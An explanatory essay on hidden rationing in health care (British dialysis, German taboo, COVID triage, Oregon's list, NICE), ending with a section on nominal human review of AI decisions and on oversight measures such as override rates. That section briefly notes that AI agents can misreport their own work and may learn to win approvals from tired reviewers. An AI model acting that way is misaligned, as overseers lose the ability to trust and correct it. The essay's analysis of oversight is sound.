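Halper estimated that treating virtually every kidney patient would cost less than £10 per taxpayer a year. Britain expanded treatment gradually. Chandna, Schulz and colleagues (1999) were still looking for a basis for limiting access, but they did so openly, in a medical journal article titled *Is there a rationale for rationing chronic dialysis?*

In the 2000s, a kidney clinic in Leeds tripled in size after new national guidance and payments to GPs for identifying kidney disease. According to *The utility and cost of embedding geriatric expertise*, many of its patients were elderly people whom doctors would once have thought unsuitable for dialysis. In 2008 the clinic added a palliative care consultant and began to offer care without dialysis as an alternative.

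This makes refusals harder to interpret. *Patient-physician communication in advanced kidney disease* describes dialysis as routine but says it may not help some people over 75 who have dementia or heart disease, and may make their lives worse. A doctor who tells such a patient today that dialysis would not suit her may be giving an honest medical opinion, but Wing's colleagues used nearly the same words to hide a shortage.

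The NHS became somewhat more open about rationing after 1991, when health authorities had to start buying care from hospitals under written contracts and so had to specify what they would pay for. Locock interviewed senior managers at three authorities in 1996 and 1997 and concluded that the contracts had contributed to more explicit refusals, which attracted enormous publicity. When the authority for Cambridge and Huntingdon refused to pay for further leukaemia treatment for a girl known as Child B, the case became national news. Locock also found that worries about rising costs were reviving interest in fixed hospital budgets and in leaving rationing decisions to doctors.

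### The German taboo

Germany's health minister, Philipp Rösler, said in 2010 that he would never lead a debate on rationing or prioritisation while in office, "for ethical reasons". Breyer opens his article with this statement and treats it as typical of all parties. He writes that anyone who recommends explicit rationing in Germany meets fierce reactions and is sometimes treated like an advocate of euthanasia. Participants in the experiments about Robert, the hospital administrator, thought worse of him merely for deliberating, which suggests why a minister might refuse even to discuss the subject.

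Schmidt gives three further reasons for the silence. Politicians feared losing votes, Germans overestimated what their economy could afford, and the idea of selecting patients recalled the Holocaust, in which "selection" was the word for choosing who would die. The last reason is particular to Germany, so other countries that avoid the subject may have different reasons.

German politicians usually define rationing as withholding necessary treatment. Breyer objects that nobody has settled what "necessary" means, for example whether it includes a drug that gives a dying patient a few more weeks. This vagueness lets a minister deny rationing by saying that whatever the system leaves out was unnecessary.

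Leaders of the medical profession preferred to speak of prioritisation. Frank Ulrich Montgomery, the president of the German Medical Association, gave the example of vaccination against swine flu in 2009, when nurses and people at high risk came first but everybody could eventually have a vaccine. He also justified setting priorities by pointing to the shortage of money in health care. Breyer replies that if money is short, the people at the bottom of the list never get treated. Either they recover anyway, in which case the treatment was of doubtful value, or they die, in which case it was necessary and the doctors have rationed it by Montgomery's own definition. A ranking turned into rationing in Oregon, which ranked 709 combinations of illness and treatment and in 1991 had enough money for only the first 587.

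Breyer defines rationing as handing out limited amounts of something below its market price. This definition is clear, but it applies almost automatically to Germany and every other country with public health care, so showing that patients lose something useful requires separate evidence.

Schmidt reports that hospitals turned away emergency patients whose treatment would cost more than their insurers paid, and filled the beds with more profitable patients who could have waited. Some transplant centres gave organs to people who could have lived for months or years without them, because healthier recipients improved a centre's survival figures. He also says that doctors gave medical reasons for financial decisions and let patients believe they were getting the best treatment available. He cites several German studies but does not estimate how common these practices were, and the number of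 patients affected is much less well documented than the official denial of rationing.

### Triage in the pandemic

During COVID-19, hospitals faced a shortage that was difficult to disguise. A hospital with ten ventilators and fourteen patients who need one tonight cannot put four of them on a waiting list. It has to triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first, or at all.

Many authorities prepared written guidelines for triage. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) reports that the medical part of such guidelines typically contained criteria for excluding patients, an estimate of each patient's risk of death (often a score based on how well the organs are working), and a requirement to reassess patients later. American states published guidelines on who should get a ventilator. Critics complained that triage protocols discriminated against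 old and disabled people. They could make this complaint because the rules were written down, and they would have had no text to cite if individual doctors had made the decisions privately.

The sociologist Kristina Orfali contrasts this American openness with European reluctance to acknowledge triage. The contrast does not establish whether European hospitals secretly turned patients away or whether any American hospital used a published protocol.

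Ordinary people may have avoided the subject as well. *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19* reports people's answers to seven moral questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common answer was 50, and the pattern was especially clear for triage. Respondents may have been avoiding the choice, or they may have thought they knew too little about medicine to make it.

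In *Denial as an ethical problem*, Farmer and Bouthillier (2025) describe this avoidance at two citizens' forums on triage that their team held in Quebec in May and June 2022. One forum was in English and the other in French, with 30 people in each. On the first day, experts explained the protocols. The participants kept proposing ways to get more beds and staff, although the organisers had told them there were none left. One person wanted to save both patients by setting up an extra bed and letting them share a machine.

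On the second day, the organisers told a story about someone who arrives at a hospital with no free beds. Farmer and Bouthillier say the participants did not accept that they had to choose until they heard this story. Most then supported a protocol based on patients' medical prospects, though a few still insisted that the answer was to buy more equipment and train more doctors.

Farmer and Bouthillier call this denial, by which they mean refusing to acknowledge a painful fact that would be obvious to others. Their evidence is thin, since denial was not among their research questions and they state that their analysis of the quotations is not systematic. A more charitable reading is that participants who ask for more beds are asking about the first-order decision, which the organisers had declared closed. Asking for more beds doesn't help a doctor who has one bed and two patients that night,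 but it is a sensible request to make of a government planning for the next wave. Triage protocols can therefore draw attention away from the number of beds, much as lotteries do.

The forums suggest that officials are not solely responsible for the silence. Some of these citizens declined to discuss who should go without, even though they had two days, expert advice and an explicit invitation to do so.

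### How often doctors say they ration

*Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians* reports a national survey of 2,541 doctors. In the previous six months, 53.1% had held back at least one type of service because of its cost to the health system. The most common were prescription drugs (48.3%) and MRI scans (44.5%). Fewer had held back a referral for surgery (20.2%), a hospital admission (18.8%) or a referral to intensive care (10.9%), and most did so less than once a month.

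These answers do not show that patients lost anything valuable. A doctor who skips a scan that would almost certainly have found nothing saves money and does the patient little harm. The figures also measure only whether doctors withheld care, so a doctor who explained the cost to every patient would count the same as one who never mentioned it.

The Dutch survey by de Ruijter and colleagues distinguishes between choosing a cheaper treatment and not telling the patient, and it covered only cases in which the more expensive treatment was also more effective. The number of doctors who had at some time chosen the cheaper treatment was about four times the number who said they never told the patient. De Ruijter and colleagues also cite a European study that put the share of doctors who ration at the bedside at 56.3%. The surveys covered different periods and used different questions, so the similar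 percentages do not mean that doctors in these countries behave alike.

Dutch doctors in academic hospitals had 17 times the odds of reporting rationing as those in general hospitals, but the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 48, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The difference may arise because academic hospitals use more of the expensive treatments that might be rationed.

Surveys of this kind miss most of the six methods. A doctor can report a drug she decided against, but not one her hospital never stocked, or a patient whose GP never referred him. The surveys may therefore understate how much care patients go without.

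In the Dutch survey, 73% of doctors agreed at least to some extent that a doctor who withholds a treatment because it is too expensive should explain this to the patient, although few of them always did so. Some added that policymakers should make these decisions, rather than doctors in the consulting room.

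## Arguments for and against hidden rationing

Some writers think there are good reasons for doctors to decide informally, and often quietly, whether to withhold an expensive treatment, though doctors who do not tell the patient may just want to avoid an unpleasant conversation. The best-known defence is Mechanic's *Dilemmas in rationing health care services* (1995).

Mechanic, an American sociologist, accepts explicit limits on total spending and on the spread of unproven technology. But he thinks doctors using their own judgment within a fixed budget will ration care for individual patients better than any published rule could.

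### What a rule leaves out

Mechanic argues that every explicit rationing rule produces cases in which treatment goes to a patient who is less healthy and wants it less, because people of the same age differ greatly in health and in how much they want to go on living with an illness. Suppose a kidney unit has one place left and a rule against treating anyone over 65. A fit woman of 66 badly wants dialysis. A man of 64 has a failing heart and dreads dialysis, but would accept the place if offered it. Under the rule, the place goes to him.

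He thinks British dialysis shows the advantage of leaving the standard unwritten. Doctors informally preferred younger patients but could make exceptions. The share of older patients rose without anyone having to repeal an age limit. However, an unwritten limit can outlast the reason for it, and a GP like the pessimistic one in Challah's survey had no published rule to check.

Discretion also lets doctors respond to patients who insist. Mechanic sees this partly as a strength, since determined patients may value the treatment most. But he admits that knowledgeable, aggressive patients do better than docile ones. Insistence also depends on education, confidence and free time. If the refusal is hidden, patients must first work out that they have been refused something, which gives a retired doctor a large advantage over a cleaner who trusts what she is told.

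Mechanic replies that powerful people get round explicit rules too. In 1961 he was having lunch with the head of the Seattle dialysis unit when word came that the state's senior senator wanted treatment for a friend. Before lunch was over, there was a plan to bypass the selection committee by calling the man a research subject. *Rationing of medical care* (1980) adds that doctors and patients evade rules they consider irrational, which creates its own subterfuge and unfairness. But the senator's friend got his place through a false label, so the story seems to support checking who breaks a rule at least as much as it supports having no rule.

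Doctors can also use discretion without hiding anything. The kidney specialist could choose the woman of 66 and tell the man that there was only one place. Mechanic himself says that American doctors should tell patients when an insurer's managers withhold a service that the doctor believes would help. His argument about flexibility therefore supports letting doctors decide, but not letting them conceal the decision.

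### How consistently people choose

Flexibility is worth having only if doctors use it well. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, tested this with 2,007 American laypeople in August 2020 and 1,256 clinicians early in 2021. Participants had to give one ventilator to one of several COVID-19 patients, all of whom would die without it. (Half of the laypeople allocated a dose of the drug remdesivir instead.) They saw two facts about each patient, and multiplying these gives the number of years that the ventilator can be expected to save:

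| Patient | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Life expectancy after surviving | Expected years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years | 2.75 |
| B | 21% | 15 years | 3.15 |
| D | 16% | 13 years | 2.08 |

Some participants chose between patients A and B, while others could also choose patient D. Patient D is worse than B in both respects, so adding D should not affect the choice between A and B. But adding D raised the share of clinicians who chose B from 37% to 45%, and the share of laypeople from 38% to 48%. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, because an inferior option draws people towards the option that is better than it. The effect did not appear among the laypeople who allocated remdesivir, so it may depend on details of the story.

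Participants then chose the policy they thought a hospital should follow. Three of the policies specified which patient to choose: the one with the best chance of survival, the highest life expectancy, or the most expected years. Among people who favoured one of these three, 44% of the clinicians and 43% of the laypeople had just chosen a different patient from the one their policy required.

Poor arithmetic probably explains part of this. Among those who favoured one of the two simpler policies, the figures fall to 27% and 31%. This implies that about 56% of the clinicians who wanted to maximise expected years picked the wrong patient, slightly more than if they had chosen between A and B at random. Presumably they did not multiply. The 27% is harder to excuse, because those clinicians only had to see which of two numbers was larger.

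They may also have changed their minds, since the question about policies came second. Heydari and colleagues reply that this order gave people a chance to choose a policy that matched what they had just done, so the true inconsistency may be greater. They conclude that hospitals need policies fixed in advance and independent people to apply them.

The results are a problem especially for hidden discretion. A doctor may fail to act even on her own values, and nobody can detect this from one private decision. But participants saw only two numbers and had no patient to talk to, so the experiment left out nearly everything that Mechanic thinks discretion is for. Fixed policies have problems too. Heydari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors in American hospitals with formal triage guidelines often ignored them and decided on the spot. The people who write a policy may also favour themselves.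 On a five-point scale, laypeople's approval of giving priority to the youngest patient fell by about 0.01 points for each year of the participant's own age, or 0.4 points over forty years.

As a compromise, Newdick and colleagues suggest making the procedure consistent and letting the outcomes vary. A triage team would consider the same things in the same way for every patient, but two teams could still reach different decisions about similar patients. They oppose relying on a formula because it makes a very hard problem look manageable and hides the difficulty "behind the algorithm". Hunter (2001), in *Rationing Healthcare*, also thinks the public wants something in between, with open procedures and room for doctors to use their experience. He borrows the phrase "muddling through elegantly" to describe this.

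### Conflict and distress

Mechanic argues for hidden rationing because openness causes conflict. Publishing a rule shows people exactly what they have lost. Those who care most will go to the newspapers, and the experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest that the public will sympathise. In the early 1990s some British health authorities stopped paying for tattoo removal, cosmetic surgery and in vitro fertilisation. Even these exclusions caused trouble, and the authorities relaxed them. A government that cannot maintain such exclusions is unlikely to refuse cancer drugs for long. Mechanic concludes that it is easier to limit the budget and let a waiting list form.

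This is a good prediction about politics, but whether it counts against openness depends on which decisions protesters overturn. A protest that reverses a mistaken refusal corrects an error, but if the refusal was sensible and one appealing patient gets it reversed, other patients will go without. Hidden rationing prevents those harmful reversals but also leaves mistaken refusals uncorrected, and it is stable partly because the people it treats badly don't know about it.

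In 1997 the *BMJ* published articles for and against explicit rationing in the same issue. The economist Joanna Coast, arguing against, identified two kinds of distress it could cause. The Economics Network's *Possible disutility associated with explicit health care rationing* (2011) lists them as deprivation disutility, which patients suffer when they learn that a treatment would help them but they can't have it, and denial disutility, which citizens suffer when they take part in refusing treatment to somebody else.

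A man with a few months to live might gain six weeks from a drug his hospital can't afford. If his doctor tells him, he will spend some of his remaining time angry about it, which is an example of deprivation disutility. If she says nothing more can be done, he may die more peacefully.

The philosopher Len Doyal argued against hidden rationing. According to the Office of Health Economics publication *Our Certain Fate*, he held that explicit criteria are essential for "the moral management of health care". Keeping the criteria from patients may make doctors' lives easier, but it does not serve patients or taxpayers. If told, the dying man could perhaps buy the drug, appeal, move to another region, or at least complain to his MP. A doctor who keeps quiet to spare him has decided for him that he would rather not know, and she also spares herself an awful conversation.

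For *The desirability of being open about health care rationing decisions*, Owen-Smith, Coast and Donovan interviewed 31 patients and 21 professionals about treatment for severe obesity and breast cancer. Nearly all the patients wanted to know how money affected their care, so Coast helped to collect evidence against her earlier position. Still, the sample was small, and patients who want to know may not be glad afterwards that they were told. *I can see where they're coming from but when you're on the end of it*, which also draws on interviews with 31 such patients, notes that the effects of explicit rationing had until then been largely a matter of conjecture.

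A doctor could ask each patient how much he wants to hear about costs, but a patient who is asked will probably guess that cost is limiting his care.

### Keeping a broken rule alive

Calabresi has given a different reason for concealment. It can limit the damage when somebody breaks an important rule. An official who openly lets a patient die to save money creates a precedent that the next official can cite. If she does it quietly, families can still appeal to the principle that nobody should die for lack of money.

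Calabresi's own views are divided. In his 1982 book on outdated statutes he mostly favoured candour. After he became a federal appeals judge, Barsotti (2014), in *A Scholar on the Bench*, asked him what had changed. He said that he is always candid as a scholar, but that a judge can stretch an old law to reach a decent result only if he can hide it, because other judges must follow the precedent if he does it openly. He compared this with torture, saying that once a court allows it in very special cases, too many other exceptions will follow.

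But in the same conversation he called himself a harsh critic of colleagues who use subterfuge too often, and said that a judge must be candid even when using it. These remarks are hard to reconcile. He does not explain them, but he may mean that a judge should at least be honest with himself about what he is doing. He does say that his role has changed and his ideas have not, because a scholar's opinions bind nobody.

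The argument about precedent is weaker for medicine than for law. A judge has to publish a reasoned opinion, which other lawyers can attack even if it disguises the real reasons, while a specialist who writes "not suitable for dialysis" leaves much less to attack. Hidden practices can also spread and weaken the norm they violate without anybody noticing. British doctors seem to have picked up the informal age limit from one another, and none of them had to defend it in public.

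Calabresi also offers a candid alternative, which he calls the second look. In a case about assisted suicide, his two colleagues wanted to strike down New York's law. He proposed sending it back to the legislature with a warning that it might be unconstitutional, so that legislators would have to decide openly whether to keep it. Similarly, each time doctors refuse a patient for lack of places, they could report the refusal to the board that set the number of places. The board would then have to reconsider its first-order decision in light of its effects.

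### Publicity and accountability

Philosophers have long objected to policies that work only in secret. In 1795 Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. A policy of telling older patients that their hearts are too weak for dialysis fails this test, because patients who knew about it would stop believing their doctors. Letting doctors choose patients within a published budget passes, as long as they give their real reasons.

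The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin turned this idea into four conditions for fair limits on care, which they called accountability for reasonableness. The people setting a limit must publish it and their reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, such as how well a treatment works. Patients must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-makers must revise it if new evidence turns up. Someone must also ensure that the other three conditions are met.

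Hidden rationing fails the first condition and therefore the third, since a patient can't appeal a refusal she doesn't know about. The conditions don't determine who should get the last ventilator. They reflect the shift to what Holm (1998), in *Goodbye to the simple solutions*, calls the second phase of priority setting, in which people stopped expecting to find one correct set of rules and paid more attention to how decisions are made.

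British law is fairly similar. As Newdick and colleagues explain, patients have a right to a fair process but not to any particular treatment. In the case of Child B, the Court of Appeal called such decisions "difficult and agonizing" and declined to make them. Being open about money can even help a health authority in court. In 2006 the authority in Swindon refused Ann Marie Rogers the breast cancer drug Herceptin. It said that cost was not the reason and that it would pay only in exceptional cases, but it could not explain what would make a case exceptional. The Court of Appeal found the policy irrational. The authority would have had a stronger case if it had said that it could not afford to treat everyone.

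Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that people will trust the result. Norwegians have a legal right to necessary care, with explicit criteria for setting priorities. All the participants in *Rationing cancer treatment*, a Norwegian interview study, supported such criteria, and one oncologist said he could not selfishly demand a very expensive drug. But they distrusted the central body that applied the criteria, and they remained concerned for the patient in front of them.

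### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to make nearly all of its rationing public. A state commission produced its first ranking of treatments in 1990 with a formula based on cost and benefit, which placed some dental work above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. The commission then moved many items by hand, so the list already reflected professional judgment before the state used it to deny anyone treatment. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying it discriminated against disabled people. It approved a revised version the next year, and the plan began in 1994.

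Oregon openly refused to pay for treatments below a line on the list. Most of these were for minor conditions that get better on their own or illnesses that treatment could do little about. Most of the transplants that had caused the original controversy were above the line. The state also used the plan to insure many more poor people, and the plan's benefits were in some respects more generous than before.

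Doctors could get around some of the refusals. The plan always paid for diagnostic visits, and many patients had more than one condition, so a sympathetic doctor could often find one above the line. Political scientists who studied the plan in the late 1990s concluded that the list had saved little money. Legislators also needed federal permission to move the line, so they could not simply cut the list when money ran short.

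Mechanic was right that open refusals would be mostly marginal and that doctors would soften them. He was less right that open rationing would be unstable, since Oregon's list survived for three decades. Oregon is due to stop using the list this way in January 2027, at the federal government's insistence, and to rely more on whether care is "medically necessary". Mechanic warned in 1995 that this phrase is vague enough to let insurers take cost into account without saying so.

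### NICE and its threshold

Lenaghan (1997) argued in *The rationing debate* for a national framework in Britain because doctors largely controlled rationing and used few agreed criteria. Two years later the government set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS in England should pay for new drugs.

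NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of that. Suppose a new drug costs £26,400 more than the existing treatment and gives the average patient one more year at 80% of full health:

£26,400 ÷ 0.8 QALYs = £33,000 per QALY

For about two decades NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, with higher limits for some severe or very rare diseases. In December 2025, as part of a drug-pricing agreement with the United States, the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026. The drug in the example would probably have failed under the old range but could pass under the new one.

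NICE has openly refused many drugs, and public pressure has reversed some of these refusals. In 2008 it provisionally rejected sunitinib, a drug for advanced kidney cancer. After protests by patients and doctors, it adopted more generous rules for life-extending treatments for terminally ill patients, and approved the drug in 2009. The government later created a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet assessed. In 2016, after the fund had repeatedly overspent, the government brought it under NICE's control.

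The patients who lose from a higher limit usually can't be identified, unlike those who gain. In 2015 economists at the University of York estimated that the NHS produces about one extra QALY for every £13,000 it spends on its existing services. If that is roughly right, a hospital that spends £33,000 on one QALY from the new drug gives up about 2.5 QALYs elsewhere. Local managers and doctors, rather than NICE, choose what to cut, for example by leaving a nursing post empty or letting a waiting list grow.

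*Rationing in the fiscal ice age* points out that understaffing a ward is as much a form of rationing as refusing a drug, but attracts little attention until there is a scandal. Its example is the hospital trust in Mid Staffordshire, where patients died because there were too few doctors and nurses. NICE has therefore made refusals of new drugs explicit while leaving the resulting cuts in other care largely hidden. *Explicit and implicit rationing* (2001) predicted a similar mixture of open exclusions at the margins and guidelines for most other care.

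### Who benefits, and whether it can be undone

Concealment benefits politicians, who avoid blame for the budget, and doctors, who avoid painful conversations and keep their patients' trust. It may benefit patients who would rather not know. It also helps pushy patients at the expense of quieter ones with the same illness. It does the most harm to patients who could have got treatment some other way if they had known the truth in time.

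Hidden rationing also gives the public some peace of mind. Coast (2001), in *Citizens, their agents and health care rationing*, describes a system of "equivocation", in which different groups collude to avoid the distress of denying care, so that explicit decisions may have little effect. In an experiment reported in *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions*, support for withdrawing a treatment that was not cost-effective was 7 percentage points higher when the decision was made at the bedside than when it was a general policy. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some people prefer to leave such decisions to doctors. Among NHS staff interviewed by Coast, Donovan and colleagues, some thought openness would be more democratic and more practical, while others expected it to have uncomfortable consequences.

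Whether anyone can later uncover hidden rationing depends largely on the records. If a kidney unit writes "no place available" in its files, an inquiry can count the refusals years later, even if nobody told the patients, but if the unit writes "unsuitable", the inquiry may never be able to separate patients whom dialysis would have harmed from those the unit had no money to treat. A hospital that withholds the real reasons from patients to spare their feelings could still record them and publish the totals every year. The totals would come too late for patients who had already died, but they would let voters see how the budget had affected care.

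Disclosing hidden rationing also damages trust, and the damage grows the longer the practice has gone on. Once people learn that doctors have disguised refusals, they have reason to doubt any doctor who says a treatment would not suit them, even an honest one. Each new minister therefore has a reason to leave the announcement to the next. *Explicit and implicit rationing* predicted in 2001 that evading responsibility would become difficult to sustain as the public grew more aware of how health services make decisions. In 2022 Sheather, in *Time to transform the rationing debate in NHS care*, was still calling for an end to "political fudges".

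## How human sign-off can hide a decision made by AI

When a kidney specialist wrote "not suitable for dialysis" because his unit was full, he was using a medical opinion to hide a decision about money. A human signature can similarly hide a decision made by a machine. The applicant gets a letter signed by an official, who did approve the decision but may have had no real chance to do anything else.

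Approval of this kind is nominal human review, which leaves the same signature in the file as effective human authority. A person has effective authority when they can understand, change and stop the decision, and do so when there is reason to.

### How an agency ends up with nominal review

Suppose a public agency decides who receives paid help at home, such as a carer who washes and dresses a disabled man each morning. It receives 10,000 applications a week, so it buys an AI system that reads each one and recommends whether to grant help.

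The agency keeps a human approver. The law may require one, or managers may think the public would never accept a machine that refuses care. The agency announces that a person will make every decision.

It then sets a caseload. Its budget covers five reviewers, who each work 40 hours a week:

5 reviewers × 40 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 cases = 72 seconds per case

Each reviewer has a target of 2,000 cases a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows 72 seconds per case without breaks or meetings. If those take up a quarter of the week, 54 seconds remain for a file that may contain a long form, a doctor's letter and a social worker's report.

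The screen shows the machine's recommendation first because this saves time, but the order also affects what the reviewer thinks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as anchoring, meaning that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. A reviewer who has already read "refuse" will probably spend her minute looking for a reason to disagree, and approve if she doesn't find one.

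Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing, so each reversal leaves the reviewer less time to check other files. Approval takes one click, but a reversal requires a written explanation and a supervisor's consent, which take the reviewer about ten minutes. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has to make 100 reversals a week, which take nearly 17 hours and leave her 42 seconds to read each file.

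Finally, the agency records the result as a human decision. Its database stores the deciding officer's name but not whether she read the file. An inspector who later checks how many applications the machine refused will therefore find none, even if officers signed off on its refusals without reading the files.

Each of these choices has an innocent explanation. Requiring reasons for a reversal, for example, makes it harder for reviewers to favour their friends. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a major change and drifting into it through inertia or procedure. Ji applies it mainly to the course of people's lives, but it also fits the agency well, where nobody ever chose to hand the decisions over to the machine.

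Disputes about whether human review is only nominal include those over nH Predict, an algorithm that American insurers have used in decisions about nursing care, and over Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted review.

### Who pays for the reviewers' time

In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, deciding how much to spend on reviewers resembles a first-order decision. It determines how much human attention is available, but it appears in the budget as an ordinary staffing figure. The decision to approve or refuse an application is visible and has a name attached to it.

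If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 10,000 cases a week require about 3,333 hours of work, or 84 reviewers, which is 79 more than the agency has. Hiring another 79 at $80,000 each would cost about $6.3 million a year. A legislator who voted against that spending can still truthfully say that she voted for human review of every application. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the applicant's family will ask why the reviewer missed the doctor's letter, and they may never learn that the reviewer had only 72 seconds to consider the case.

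The parallel with Calabresi and Bobbitt is inexact because their second-order decision is about who gets the scarce good, and the agency avoids that choice. The scarce good here is attention, and the agency gives everyone the same tiny amount, like the hospitals that give all patients less care so that none can complain of being refused.

The five reviewers could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 600 cases, while the machine decided the other 9,400. They could pick the cases where the machine's confidence was lowest, or where a wrong refusal would do the most harm. The decisions would probably be better, but the agency would have to tell 9,400 people a week that a machine had decided their cases.

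### Humanwashing, fictional oversight and tired approvers

Several papers from 2026 describe arrangements like this one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares them to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The paper criticizes the phrase "human in the loop", which people use to suggest that an AI system is safe without explaining what the human does.

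The phrase "in the loop" has been traced partly to robotics. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and an engineer can put a person into that circuit. A system that decides applications has no such circuit, since its output goes to the applicant and usually doesn't return. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending her information without expecting her to act on it. An agency can therefore use the phrase for anyone from an official who decides each case herself to one who only gets a copy of the result.

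Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for supervision by a reviewer who cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgment. They describe how even a reviewer who starts out conscientious can end up in this position. Each time the machine is right, she relies on it a little more, whether or not she has independent evidence that she should. Serious errors may be too rare to correct her. Kasneci and Kasneci call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt".

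Mitchell and her co-authors write about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little direction. A coding agent may ask a programmer for permission to continue so often that the programmer stops reading the requests closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Reading everything may not be feasible anyway, because agents produce plans, logs and intermediate results faster than people can review them. Some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although agents can give misleading accounts of their own work.

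Nominal approval may also affect later versions of a system. If the developer trains the system to get more approvals, tired reviewers will reward summaries that are confident and easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it.

All three papers are mainly arguments, so they cannot show how common nominal review is. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys that ask people who check AI decisions, among other things, how often they overrule the machine, and field studies of how these people work.

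### Experiments on deference to machines

There is better evidence that people defer to machines even when they could notice an error. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that professional pilots in classic flight-simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though the information they needed was available in the cockpit.

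In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

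Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These radiologists were doing their own specialist work and had no quota of 2,000 cases a week. However, the experiment compared good advice with bad advice and had no comparison without advice, so the difference reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

A broader analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. As Wilson and colleagues report, it found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By this comparison, the combination did worse in tasks that required a decision and better in creative tasks. It also tended to do worse when the AI was better than the human, and better when it was not.

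The analysis shows that adding a human to a machine doesn't reliably correct the machine's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues infer from it that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a reviewer alone decides 70% of cases correctly, the machine alone 90%, and the two together 85%. The combination is worse than the machine but much better than the reviewer. Improving the machine could raise both its own accuracy and the combination's, even if the combination remained less accurate than the machine.

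### Delegation and blame

An agency may want to hand over decisions for reasons other than speed. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) examines why people avoid making choices themselves. (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote an earlier article on the subject, use "second-order decision" to mean a decision about how to decide, such as choosing to follow a rule or toss a coin. Calabresi and Bobbitt use the term differently.) Delegation usually takes little thought beforehand and leaves the hard work to someone else. People delegate when they lack information or dislike choosing, but also when they want to avoid responsibility.

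Sunstein gives the example of a legislature that passes a vague standard, such as "reasonable accommodation" of disabled people, and leaves an agency to decide what it requires. Legislators can expect the agency to get the blame when something goes wrong. He does not think that wanting to avoid blame always makes delegation bad. Many countries have independent central banks partly so that somebody can make necessary but unpopular decisions.

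A machine is an unusual delegate because hardly anyone is satisfied with blaming it. A family whose father died after losing his carer will want to know which person was responsible. The agency in the example can point to the reviewer, and the reviewer can say she followed the system's recommendation. British officials and kidney doctors held each other responsible in much the same way.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible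 for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

A 2018 death in Arizona shows how this can happen and why it can be hard to judge. An Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had apparently been watching her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

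Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations name someone responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system. In the home-care example, that could be the manager who sets the caseload. The manager would then have a reason to care whether 72 seconds is enough.

### Telling nominal review from effective authority

The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that human reviewers reverse. An agency with a 5% override rate may cite it as proof that its reviewers exercise independent judgment.

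Suppose the machine gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80% of these errors, which is 400, and wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,500 correct answers, which is 95, so they reverse 495 cases in total. Another team that reverses 495 cases at random catches only about 25 errors, because 5% of the recommendations are wrong.

| | Careful review | Random reversals | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
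| Cases overridden | 495 | 495 | 0 |
| Machine errors corrected | 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Correct answers reversed | 95 | 470 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 195 | 945 | 500 |

The two teams have identical override rates, but careful review removes most of the errors, while random reversals nearly double them. Few reviewers would reverse cases at random on purpose, but one who knows that her manager expects an override rate of about 5% might send back a few untidy files each afternoon. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

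A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci note that when reviewers approve nearly everything, the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reviewing at all.

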